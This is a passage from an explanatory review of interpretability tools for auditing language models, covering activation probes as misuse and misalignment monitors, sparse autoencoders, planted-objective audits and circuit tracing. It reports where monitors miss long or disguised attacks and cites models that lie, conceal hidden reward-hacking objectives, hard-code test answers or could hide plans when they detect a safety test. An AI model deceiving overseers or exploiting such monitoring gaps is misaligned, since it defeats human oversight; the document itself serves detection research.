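| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
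|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The first probe missed nearly all long attacks because it averaged its score over every token. If a 100-token request scores 10 per token and all other text scores 0, the average is 5 in a 200-token prompt but only about 0.001 in a 900,000-token prompt. Using the highest moving average solves this, but a long harmless prompt has many more chances to produce one high value by chance. The attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, applies a small neural network to each token, then takes a weighted average within each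 ten-token window and keeps the highest average. It did well on long prompts without training on them, but still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. In the researchers' tests, sending the cases where the probe was least certain, 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower estimated error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

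Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger system, which combines a probe with a separate language model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window during training so that a single odd token would not flag an exchange. In a trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor, but this rate does not measure how many harmful exchanges it missed. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks. Both results are for the whole system, not for the probe alone.

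OpenAI uses probes to detect misconduct by its own models as well as misuse. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first of four monitoring layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, accepting more false alarms, and that a language model reviews what they flag. OpenAI sends the most advanced training runs and internal coding traffic directly to the reviewing model, without using probes first.

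OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Random sampling does not require naming a property in advance, but it is slow. If the probes missed some kind of misconduct entirely, it would have to occur 59 times for the reviewer to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

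## Sparse autoencoders that learn a list of features

An auditor looking for a property that nobody has thought to name needs a method that derives a list of candidates from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list, made up of directions, without labels. Its latents rarely beat ordinary probes at detecting a named property, so the list is its main attraction for an audit. The directions need not line up with neurons, and there can be far more directions than neurons. In principle, an SAE can therefore handle features that are misaligned with the neurons and features that outnumber them, but an audit also needs the list to be complete.

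### How an SAE rewrites an activation vector

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of values z, one for each latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its value and adds up the results:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Here E contains the encoder's weights, each d is a latent's direction, b and c are learned constants, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The developer runs the model on ordinary text, records the activation vectors, and trains the SAE to minimise

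loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared distance |h − ĥ|² measures the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight. The directions must have length one, or the penalty must take their length into account. Otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

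The three features that shared two neurons earlier had directions 120 degrees apart, say (1, 0) for "French", (−0.5, 0.87) for "contract" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "question". Suppose an SAE has learned exactly these directions, also uses them as encoder weights, and has an encoder constant of −0.2 for each latent. An English contract that gives the contract feature the value 2 produces the activation vector (−1, 1.73).

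1. The dot products with the French, contract and question directions are −1, 2 and −1.
2. Adding the constant gives −1.2, 1.8 and −1.2.
3. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the latent values are 0, 1.8 and 0.
4. The decoder multiplies the contract direction by 1.8, and the reconstruction is (−0.9, 1.56).

The SAE identified the right feature but gave it a slightly low value. Neuron 1 alone could not have identified the feature, because a question of the same strength would also set that neuron to −1.

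Many other latent values would rebuild the same activation vector. The three directions add up to zero, so raising every latent by 1 leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The sparsity penalty decides between these possibilities. With λ = 0.4, the losses are as follows:

| French, contract, question | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.8, 0 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
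| 1, 3, 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The penalty makes the solution with three active latents much worse than those with only one. It also makes an activation of 1.8 slightly better than the true value of 2, so SAEs trained this way tend to underestimate how strongly a feature is active.

A TopK SAE avoids this bias by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latent values. With k = 1 and no encoder constant, it would give the contract latent exactly 2. But a fixed k doesn't suit every input. A French contract has two active features, so an SAE with k = 1 could represent only one of them. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

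After training, someone still has to work out what each latent means, usually by reading the text that activates it most strongly. The labels can therefore be wrong in the same ways as neuron labels.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders after failing to build a language model with readable neurons (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several things.

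They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose each input has exactly one of four equally common features, each feature calls for a different next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model can assign all its probability to the right token when A is present, but must otherwise split it equally among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features.

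The team then trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied one SAE with 4,096 latents in detail. They preferred SAEs to stronger sparse optimisation methods partly because those might recover features that the model could not access. An SAE's encoder is built much like one of the model's MLP layers, so its ability to read features should be similar to the model's.

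A member of the team scored latents and neurons from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. The score combined his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the text that activated the unit and the tokens the unit made more likely. He judged samples from the whole range of activations because earlier studies had looked mainly at the strongest ones. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. He was the only rater and scored 162 units of a very small model, but the gap is too large to be explained by his personal judgment alone.

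One latent responded to Hebrew text and made Hebrew characters more likely to come next. Its correlation with the closest matching neuron was only 0.1, and the researchers found no neuron with Hebrew among its strongest examples. An auditor searching for "Hebrew" in neuron labels based on those examples would have found nothing, even though the model's activations contained the property. Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and found that 92% of the latents had directions spread over many neurons, while only 4% could each be accounted for by a single neuron.

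In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Since the coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons, they also compared a sample of latents with every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

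Some of the latents responded to deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. When the researchers fixed a latent for secrecy at five times its maximum value, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before this answer, and raising it to twice its maximum led Claude to admit that it could not forget the word. An unsupervised list can include features, such as this one, that researchers might not have thought to build a probe for.

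These interventions are evidence that the latents can influence behaviour, but they do not establish that Claude was prone to deceive anyone. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying.

The names given to latents can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Only its strong activations fit the name. An auditor who took such a name literally could raise false alarms or overlook what the weaker activations represent.

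### Concepts without a latent

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their list of features was by looking for concepts that Claude clearly knew. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the SAE with 34 million latents. They thought it quite likely that their list was orders of magnitude short of all Claude's features.

Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how common it was. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million live ones. Among the chemical elements, cities, animals and foods that the researchers checked, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent if it occurred slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. They estimate that an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept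 that occurs once in a billion tokens.

This is a problem for audits because the most concerning features may be rare in the text used to train the SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text without any conversations in Claude's chat format, where a signal such as "this conversation is a safety test" would matter most. SAEs can work on unfamiliar inputs, and some of these latents responded to images although the SAEs were trained only on text. But if an SAE has no latent for a feature, an auditor cannot use that SAE to see the feature on any input.

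An SAE may represent a concept through a combination of latents even if no single latent stands for it. For example, an SAE without a latent for New York City might represent it with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State. An auditor could recover the concept by reading the two together, but would have to know which combination to look for.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what share of features SAEs recover by creating artificial activations with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. SAEs with 3,200 latents explained about 71% of the variance in these activations, which would normally count as fairly good. Yet three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the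 feature directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, even with 32 features per dimension, while the other three designs recovered almost none. Unlike these random features, real features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies, so the percentages do not carry over to language models. But the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

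Researchers can test SAEs on real activations by using models trained on board-game moves, because the state of the board is known. Shi and colleagues review a study in which the best SAEs for a chess model scored 0.48 for coverage of board properties, while linear probes scored 0.98. The model had represented nearly all of the properties, but many had no SAE latent that identified them well.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

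The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the one-layer model's MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's loss rose 21% as much as it would have if they had switched off the whole MLP block. With 131,072 latents instead of 4,096, and a weaker sparsity penalty, this figure fell to 5.5%.

Adding latents may not remove the remainder altogether. Shi and colleagues cite a curve fitted to SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of the variance is

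0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, with a lower limit of 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation and may not hold for better SAEs. The remainder also contains errors in the values of features that the SAE did find, so missing features need not account for all of it.

Even a very small remainder can contain something dangerous. In the 4,096-neuron example, suppose the noise on each neuron has a variance of 1 and 1% of conversations are safety tests. The noise has a total variance of 4,096. The safety-test feature shifts the activation vector by 8, so it adds a variance of 8² × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.63, which is about 0.015% of the total. An SAE could explain 99.9% of the variance and still omit this feature, even though a probe could detect it almost perfectly.

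In an experiment reviewed by Shi and colleagues, researchers found a similar mismatch between variance and influence in a real model. They split activation vectors for various concepts into two parts, one of which contained 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that smaller part for the corresponding part of another concept's vector put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the larger part.

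### Splitting and absorption

As an SAE gets larger, one broad latent often splits into several narrower ones. In the one-layer model, an SAE with 512 latents had one for base64-encoded data. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One responded more to letters, one responded more to digits, and one responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco became two in the next larger SAE and eleven in the largest.

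Splitting can reveal finer features, but the training loss can also cause it when there are none to find. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data with two true features, for which a dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. An auditor therefore cannot infer from the number of latents how many features a model has, or how many are still missing from the dictionary. Splitting also makes labels harder to search, because a large SAE may divide a dangerous feature into pieces that each look unimportant. A small SAE may instead merge the dangerous feature with harmless ones under a broad label.

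Splitting at least keeps the information under related labels. In absorption, a latent that seems to represent a clear property is inactive on some inputs that have it, and another latent carries the missing information. This can happen when one feature occurs only together with a broader one. Suppose "deceiving an evaluator" (direction w₂) is active only when "deception" (direction w₁) is, each has the value 1 when active, and the two directions are perpendicular. An SAE with one latent for each feature would have a total latent activity of 2 whenever somebody deceives an evaluator.

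The SAE can lower its penalty by giving the evaluator latent the combined direction w₁ + w₂ and learning to keep the deception latent at zero when w₂ is present. One latent with the value 1 then rebuilds the same activation vector. Even if the penalty is scaled by the length of w₁ + w₂, which is √2, it falls from 2 to 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect, and every text that activates the deception latent involves deception. But an auditor who monitors that latent will miss exactly the cases in which the model deceives an evaluator.

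The other latent in this example would at least have an alarming label, but Shi and colleagues describe a real case in Gemma-2-2B where it did not. One latent responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short", which had a separate latent. When the researchers set that separate latent to zero, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 logits, the units in which a model scores possible next tokens, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. A label such as "the word *short*" would not show that the latent also carried information about the word's first letter.

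In a comparison of seven SAE designs, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption in six. An auditor who enlarges an SAE to capture rare concepts may therefore cause the latents for common concepts to miss more cases.

### Why good scores do not certify a list

If an SAE had found the complete set of features, training it again from different random weights should produce the same list. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), among others, as evidence that SAEs are highly sensitive to their starting weights and settings. Some latents do recur, though. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer from a different random start, and its SAE had a latent for Arabic script whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the original latent. But they selected such examples for close study, so these are weak evidence about the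 list as a whole.

Runs may disagree because each missed features that the other found, or because they divided the same information differently. Shi and colleagues report that some studies recover stable subspaces, meaning that groups of latents from different runs cover the same part of the activation space even though the individual directions differ. In either case, an auditor cannot treat one run's latents as the definitive list.

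Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and an auditor might try the same with two SAEs. If each SAE found 1,000 features and 600 were the same, the estimated total would be 1,000 × 1,000 / 600, or about 1,667. This assumes that every feature is equally likely to be found. But SAEs are more likely to learn common features, which both will tend to find, so the estimate would be too low. Even two SAEs that learned exactly the same features could both miss a rare one.

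Benchmark scores have a different weakness. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language-model activations with some components fixed at random values, or with each decoder direction held close to its random starting point. They then compared these with fully trained SAEs:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels predict activations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
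| Detecting concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts by changing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the version with restricted directions, each direction could move no more than 37 degrees from its start. If the starting directions are uniformly random in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the nearest of 73,728 is about 84 degrees from a given feature. A latent could then get no closer to that feature than about 47 degrees, a cosine of 0.68. Latents that far from the model's features could still get readable labels and good scores.

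Given these results, an auditor cannot cite these scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's own features. The results do not show that trained SAEs are equivalent to random ones. Even in the partly random versions, training adjusted the remaining weights and thresholds. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs with a random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones on a task that required controlling a known computation in GPT-2 by changing a few latents.

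The benchmarks can also be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that scores on two of six common benchmarks could fall as an SAE received more training. Shi and colleagues report that, on artificial data, one of these two benchmarks ranked 11 of 35 trained SAEs above an SAE with 4,096 correct directions and exact feature values. A test based on 113 detection tasks was the most reliable, but it still distinguished poorly between similar SAEs.

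### Audits with a planted answer

An incomplete list can still help an auditor find a problem. Researchers measure how much it helps by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit biases in the system that had scored its answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. SAEs alone do not account for the teams' success. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that auditors using tools such as SAEs had been unable to identify the root cause without access to the training data.

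Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, so they could repeat the audit many times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one of each pair then received stronger training against confessing.

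The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It could chat with the target model and sometimes had one additional tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model.

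The SAE tool ran each target on 50 general prompts, listed the 50 most active latents at each token, and discarded positions where the latents had no common theme. It helped a great deal with one target, which was biased against AI regulation. Using chat alone, the agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. Two of the prompting tools did better on the same model, with 15 of 16.

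In another case, the model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to their tests. The SAE produced a useful clue, an active latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent did not follow it up, but asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable auditor might have done better with the same latents.

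The tool's design probably limited it too. A general prompt may not activate a feature that matters only in a particular situation, such as a conversation with an Anthropic researcher. Goodfire had also built the SAEs for the original Llama model, not for the 56 altered versions, so the SAEs may have had no latents for what the later training added. AuditBench is therefore good evidence that giving an agent a list of active latents is not enough to make it a good auditor, but weaker evidence about what a human expert could achieve with an SAE trained on the target model.

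Other tools that read or changed the models' activations also had mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools, including SAEs, raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a noisy tool can distract an agent from questions that would have worked.

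Even the best success rate would not support a finding of safety. The earlier example assumed a 10% chance of a dangerous feature and a 1% false-alarm rate. If an audit that detects 58% of such features found nothing, that chance would fall only to 4.5%. The real false-alarm rate is unknown, because every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour and the agent always had to submit ten guesses. The planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than ones that arise on their own, since narrow training of this kind tends to leave readable traces in a model's activations.

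An auditor cannot tell from an ordinary SAE whether a latent is unusual or one that any similar model would have. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) addresses this by comparing the target model with four reference models. Wu and Che train a shared dictionary on the reference models and use it to reconstruct as much of the target's activations as possible. They then train a separate SAE on what remains, so that its latents describe what the reference models do not account for.

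Wu and Che tested the method by planting three objectives in Mistral and Qwen models, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and advocating the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles. The latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six test runs, three on each model. They also trained an ordinary SAE for comparison, on Mistral only, and it did not produce this result.

This approach makes anomalies easier to find, but it does not make the list complete. If the reference models share a dangerous feature with the target, the shared dictionary may reconstruct that feature, in which case it will not appear as an anomaly. What the dictionary fails to reconstruct also includes far more than planted objectives. It left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% in Qwen's. The SAE trained on this remainder can also miss rare features, as any SAE can.

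Some newer methods train a language model to describe a whole activation vector in words instead of using a fixed list of features. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation vector. In AuditBench, they exposed the bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for SAEs. A natural language autoencoder from Anthropic uses one copy of the model to describe an activation vector and another to rebuild the vector from the description, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions explain about 60% to 80% of the variance, and an agent using such an autoencoder found the root cause of the behaviour in Marks and colleagues' model without the training data. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation vector without correctly explaining what it does. For instance, a description might say that the model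 is reacting to words like "sorry" and has decided to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for an accurate reconstruction, so training might not penalise a false claim about the decision. The method's developers recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means, such as changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are least available for hidden objectives and strategic deception, where nobody knows the right answer unless researchers planted it.

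## Circuit tracing from features to output

A list of active features can show what information a model's activations contain, but not what the model does with it. Researchers call the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour a circuit. Circuit tracing follows the influence of one feature on the next until it reaches the output. For example, if a probe detects that a model represents the current conversation as a safety test, a trace might show whether that signal contributes to the model's refusal of a request. Evidence that it does would support L5 (causal deployment) on the scale of Shi and colleagues. If the explanation also predicts what happens in new cases, that is evidence for L6 (mechanistic faithfulness).

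### Transcoders and the replacement model

Circuits are hard to trace with ordinary SAEs. A signal from a latent in one layer to a latent in a later one must pass through an MLP block, where it usually spreads over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The first latent's effect on the second therefore depends on the rest of the input.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda turned to transcoders in 2024 to get around this. A transcoder's encoder reads the MLP block's input and its decoder predicts the block's output, so it replaces the nonlinear step instead of describing the activations on one side of it. The direct influence of an active latent on a later one is then

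influence = z × (d · u)

where z is the earlier latent's value, d is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and u is the list of encoder weights with which the later latent reads the stream. Only z changes from one input to the next. The rest comes from the transcoders' weights, so it describes the original model only as far as the transcoders imitate it well.

Studies disagree on whether transcoders perform as well as SAEs. According to Shi and colleagues, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while a team that released a large open collection of SAEs found transcoders strictly worse on six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both groups acknowledged that differences in tuning might have affected their comparisons.

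In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

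A replacement model substitutes the transcoder for all the MLP blocks. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers made the test fairly hard by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original this often cannot explain it directly.

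### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model for each prompt they want to explain. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which control how much information moves from one token to another. They also record the numbers its normalisation steps divide by. The local model uses these recorded values as constants. At each token and layer, it also has an error node, which adds the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. With these corrections, the local model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The researchers build it to match, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

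Each latent's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier latents, error nodes and the tokens of the prompt. Each contribution is the source's value multiplied by a gradient, which is the change in the latent's input per unit of change in the source. These gradients are exact even for large changes, because every step between two latents is linear. A single backward pass from a latent gives the gradients for all its sources.

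In an attribution graph, the nodes are tokens, latents and error nodes, and the edges are the contributions from one node to another. Suppose a latent that makes the model output "Austin" receives 2.0 from a latent for Texas, 1.5 from a latent for naming a capital and −0.3 from an error node, for a total input of 3.2. If the "Austin" latent becomes active only above a threshold of 2, it needs both positive contributions, since removing the Texas latent would leave 1.2 and removing the capital latent would leave 1.7.

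Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They first turn the edges into each node into shares of their total size, ignoring signs. In the example, the sizes add up to 3.8, and Texas has a share of 53%, the capital latent 39% and the error node 8%. To get the influence of a longer path, they multiply the shares along it. If a latent for Dallas provides 70% of the input to the Texas latent, its influence on "say Austin" through Texas is 0.7 × 0.53, or 0.37. The total over all paths is

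B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A is the table of shares between nodes, and A², A³ and so on cover paths of two, three or more steps. The researchers keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Hundreds of nodes may still be left, so the researchers group those that play similar roles by hand.

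The graph describes the replacement model, so its links are only hypotheses about the original model. To test a link, the researchers change a group of latents in the original model, for example by reversing the sign of their values, and check whether other latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of latents in the 18-layer model, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier latent.

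The local model's predictions become less accurate in layers further from a change. One layer after the change, its response pointed in much the same direction as the original model's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. These tests are also somewhat lenient, because the researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during interventions, and in their case studies they usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

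Cross-layer latents conveniently shorten graphs but can misrepresent the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph based on separate transcoders for each layer included a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents in the first layer. It also hid a pattern in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model uses that pattern, the shorter graph leads to the correct output but misrepresents how the model computes it.

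### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

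In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then suppressed each group of latents in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but had little effect on those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the latents for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. One would expect these effects if the two groups have separate functions.

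The researchers ran a stronger test by swapping one state for another. They traced the same question about Oakland and found latents for California where the first graph had latents for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step account predicts this answer, whereas a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain it. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, so the mechanism may be partly specific to states.

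The swap is much better evidence of a feature's role than a neuron label is. A label such as "Texas" describes what activates a unit, while the swap shows that the model looks up the capital of whichever state the latents represent.

Lindsey and colleagues judge that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even there, they say, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does.

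### Faithfulness and completeness

Intervening on a few latents tests individual links in a circuit. To judge the whole circuit, researchers use two further measures, which Arora and colleagues define using mean ablation. Mean ablation sets a unit to its average value over a dataset, so that it no longer carries information about the particular input.

Suppose the model reads "The parents" and must choose between "are" and "is". Its score is the amount by which it prefers the right verb, measured in logits. The researchers measure the score of the full model, of the circuit alone with everything else ablated, of the model without the circuit, and of an emptied model in which they have ablated every unit under study. Then

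faithfulness = (circuit alone − emptied model) / (full model − emptied model)

completeness = (model without the circuit − emptied model) / (full model − emptied model)

If the full model scores 4.0, the emptied model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.8 and the model without the circuit 0.7, the results are

faithfulness = (3.8 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.94

completeness = (0.7 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.06

The ideal faithfulness is 1, and the ideal completeness is 0 because removing a complete circuit should leave nothing that can do the task.

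A circuit can be faithful without being complete. If the model without the circuit scored 3.0 instead of 0.7, completeness would be 0.71, meaning the rest of the model could do most of the task by another route. An auditor who found only this circuit could correctly explain one way the model produces the behaviour, but switching the circuit off would leave most of the behaviour intact.

Both measures use averages over a dataset, so errors on different inputs can cancel out. If the full model scores 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit alone scores 5 on one and 3 on the other, faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though the circuit's score differs from the model's on both sentences.

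Ameisen and colleagues also report a "completeness score", but theirs is a different measure, with an ideal value of 1. It is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from latents or tokens rather than error nodes, and it averaged 0.80 for their largest cross-layer transcoder on the 18-layer model. Their stricter replacement score counts only the influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through any error node. It averaged 0.61, so 39% of the influence passed through error nodes, which the graph leaves unexplained.

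### One input at a time

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, and a circuit based on a dataset explains one task. Tracing therefore covers too little of what the model might do for an audit.

If a dangerous feature affects the output on one prompt in 1,000, an auditor who traces 100 randomly chosen prompts has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one affected prompt. If tracing also gives a clear result on only a quarter of prompts, the chance of finding the feature falls to about 2.5%. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph when the method works, so tracing 100 prompts could take 100 to 200 hours. Tracing is far more useful once an auditor has something to explain, such as a suspicious answer or an alarm from a probe.

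Even on the right prompt, the graph may omit the important step. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to latents active just after option B, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. That step depended on the model's attention patterns, which the method treats as given.

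Features can also matter by being inactive. In Haiku, "can't answer" latents are active by default, and latents for familiar names switch them off. Explaining why the model makes up an answer about someone whose name is only partly familiar requires finding out why the "can't answer" latents were off. The graphs include only active latents by default, so a model that recognised a safety test and therefore suppressed a harmful plan could produce a graph with no trace of the plan.

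Circuit tracing also has trouble with unusual inputs, including the disguised prompts that attackers have a strong incentive to write. When the researchers traced a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They could see that latents related to refusal were active but could not trace what had activated them.

Lindsey and colleagues had some success investigating a model with a hidden objective. Like the model in the audit by Marks and colleagues, it was trained to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers. They found a latent for these biases that was active on all 100 short questions and statements in chat format, but on only one of the 100 without the formatting. When asked for a one-line poem, the model often added a second poem about the task, one of the behaviours the scoring system supposedly favoured. Suppressing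 the latents for the biases lowered the probability of starting the second poem from about 48% to 12%.

In another case, the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. Most of the influence on this answer came from latents for ordinary cooking subjects, such as herbs, without passing through the bias latents. Training had apparently connected these cooking latents directly to chocolate. An auditor who removed the latents for the hidden objective might therefore leave some of the associated behavior in place.

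The researchers knew what training had planted in the model, and the text used to train the transcoder included the invented study describing the biases. They think the method would very likely miss a safety-relevant computation under less favourable conditions. They conclude that finding no problem would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

### Tracing with neurons

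Transcoders introduce reconstruction errors and may compute an output differently from the model. An auditor could avoid both problems by tracing the original neurons, if the resulting circuits were small enough to study.

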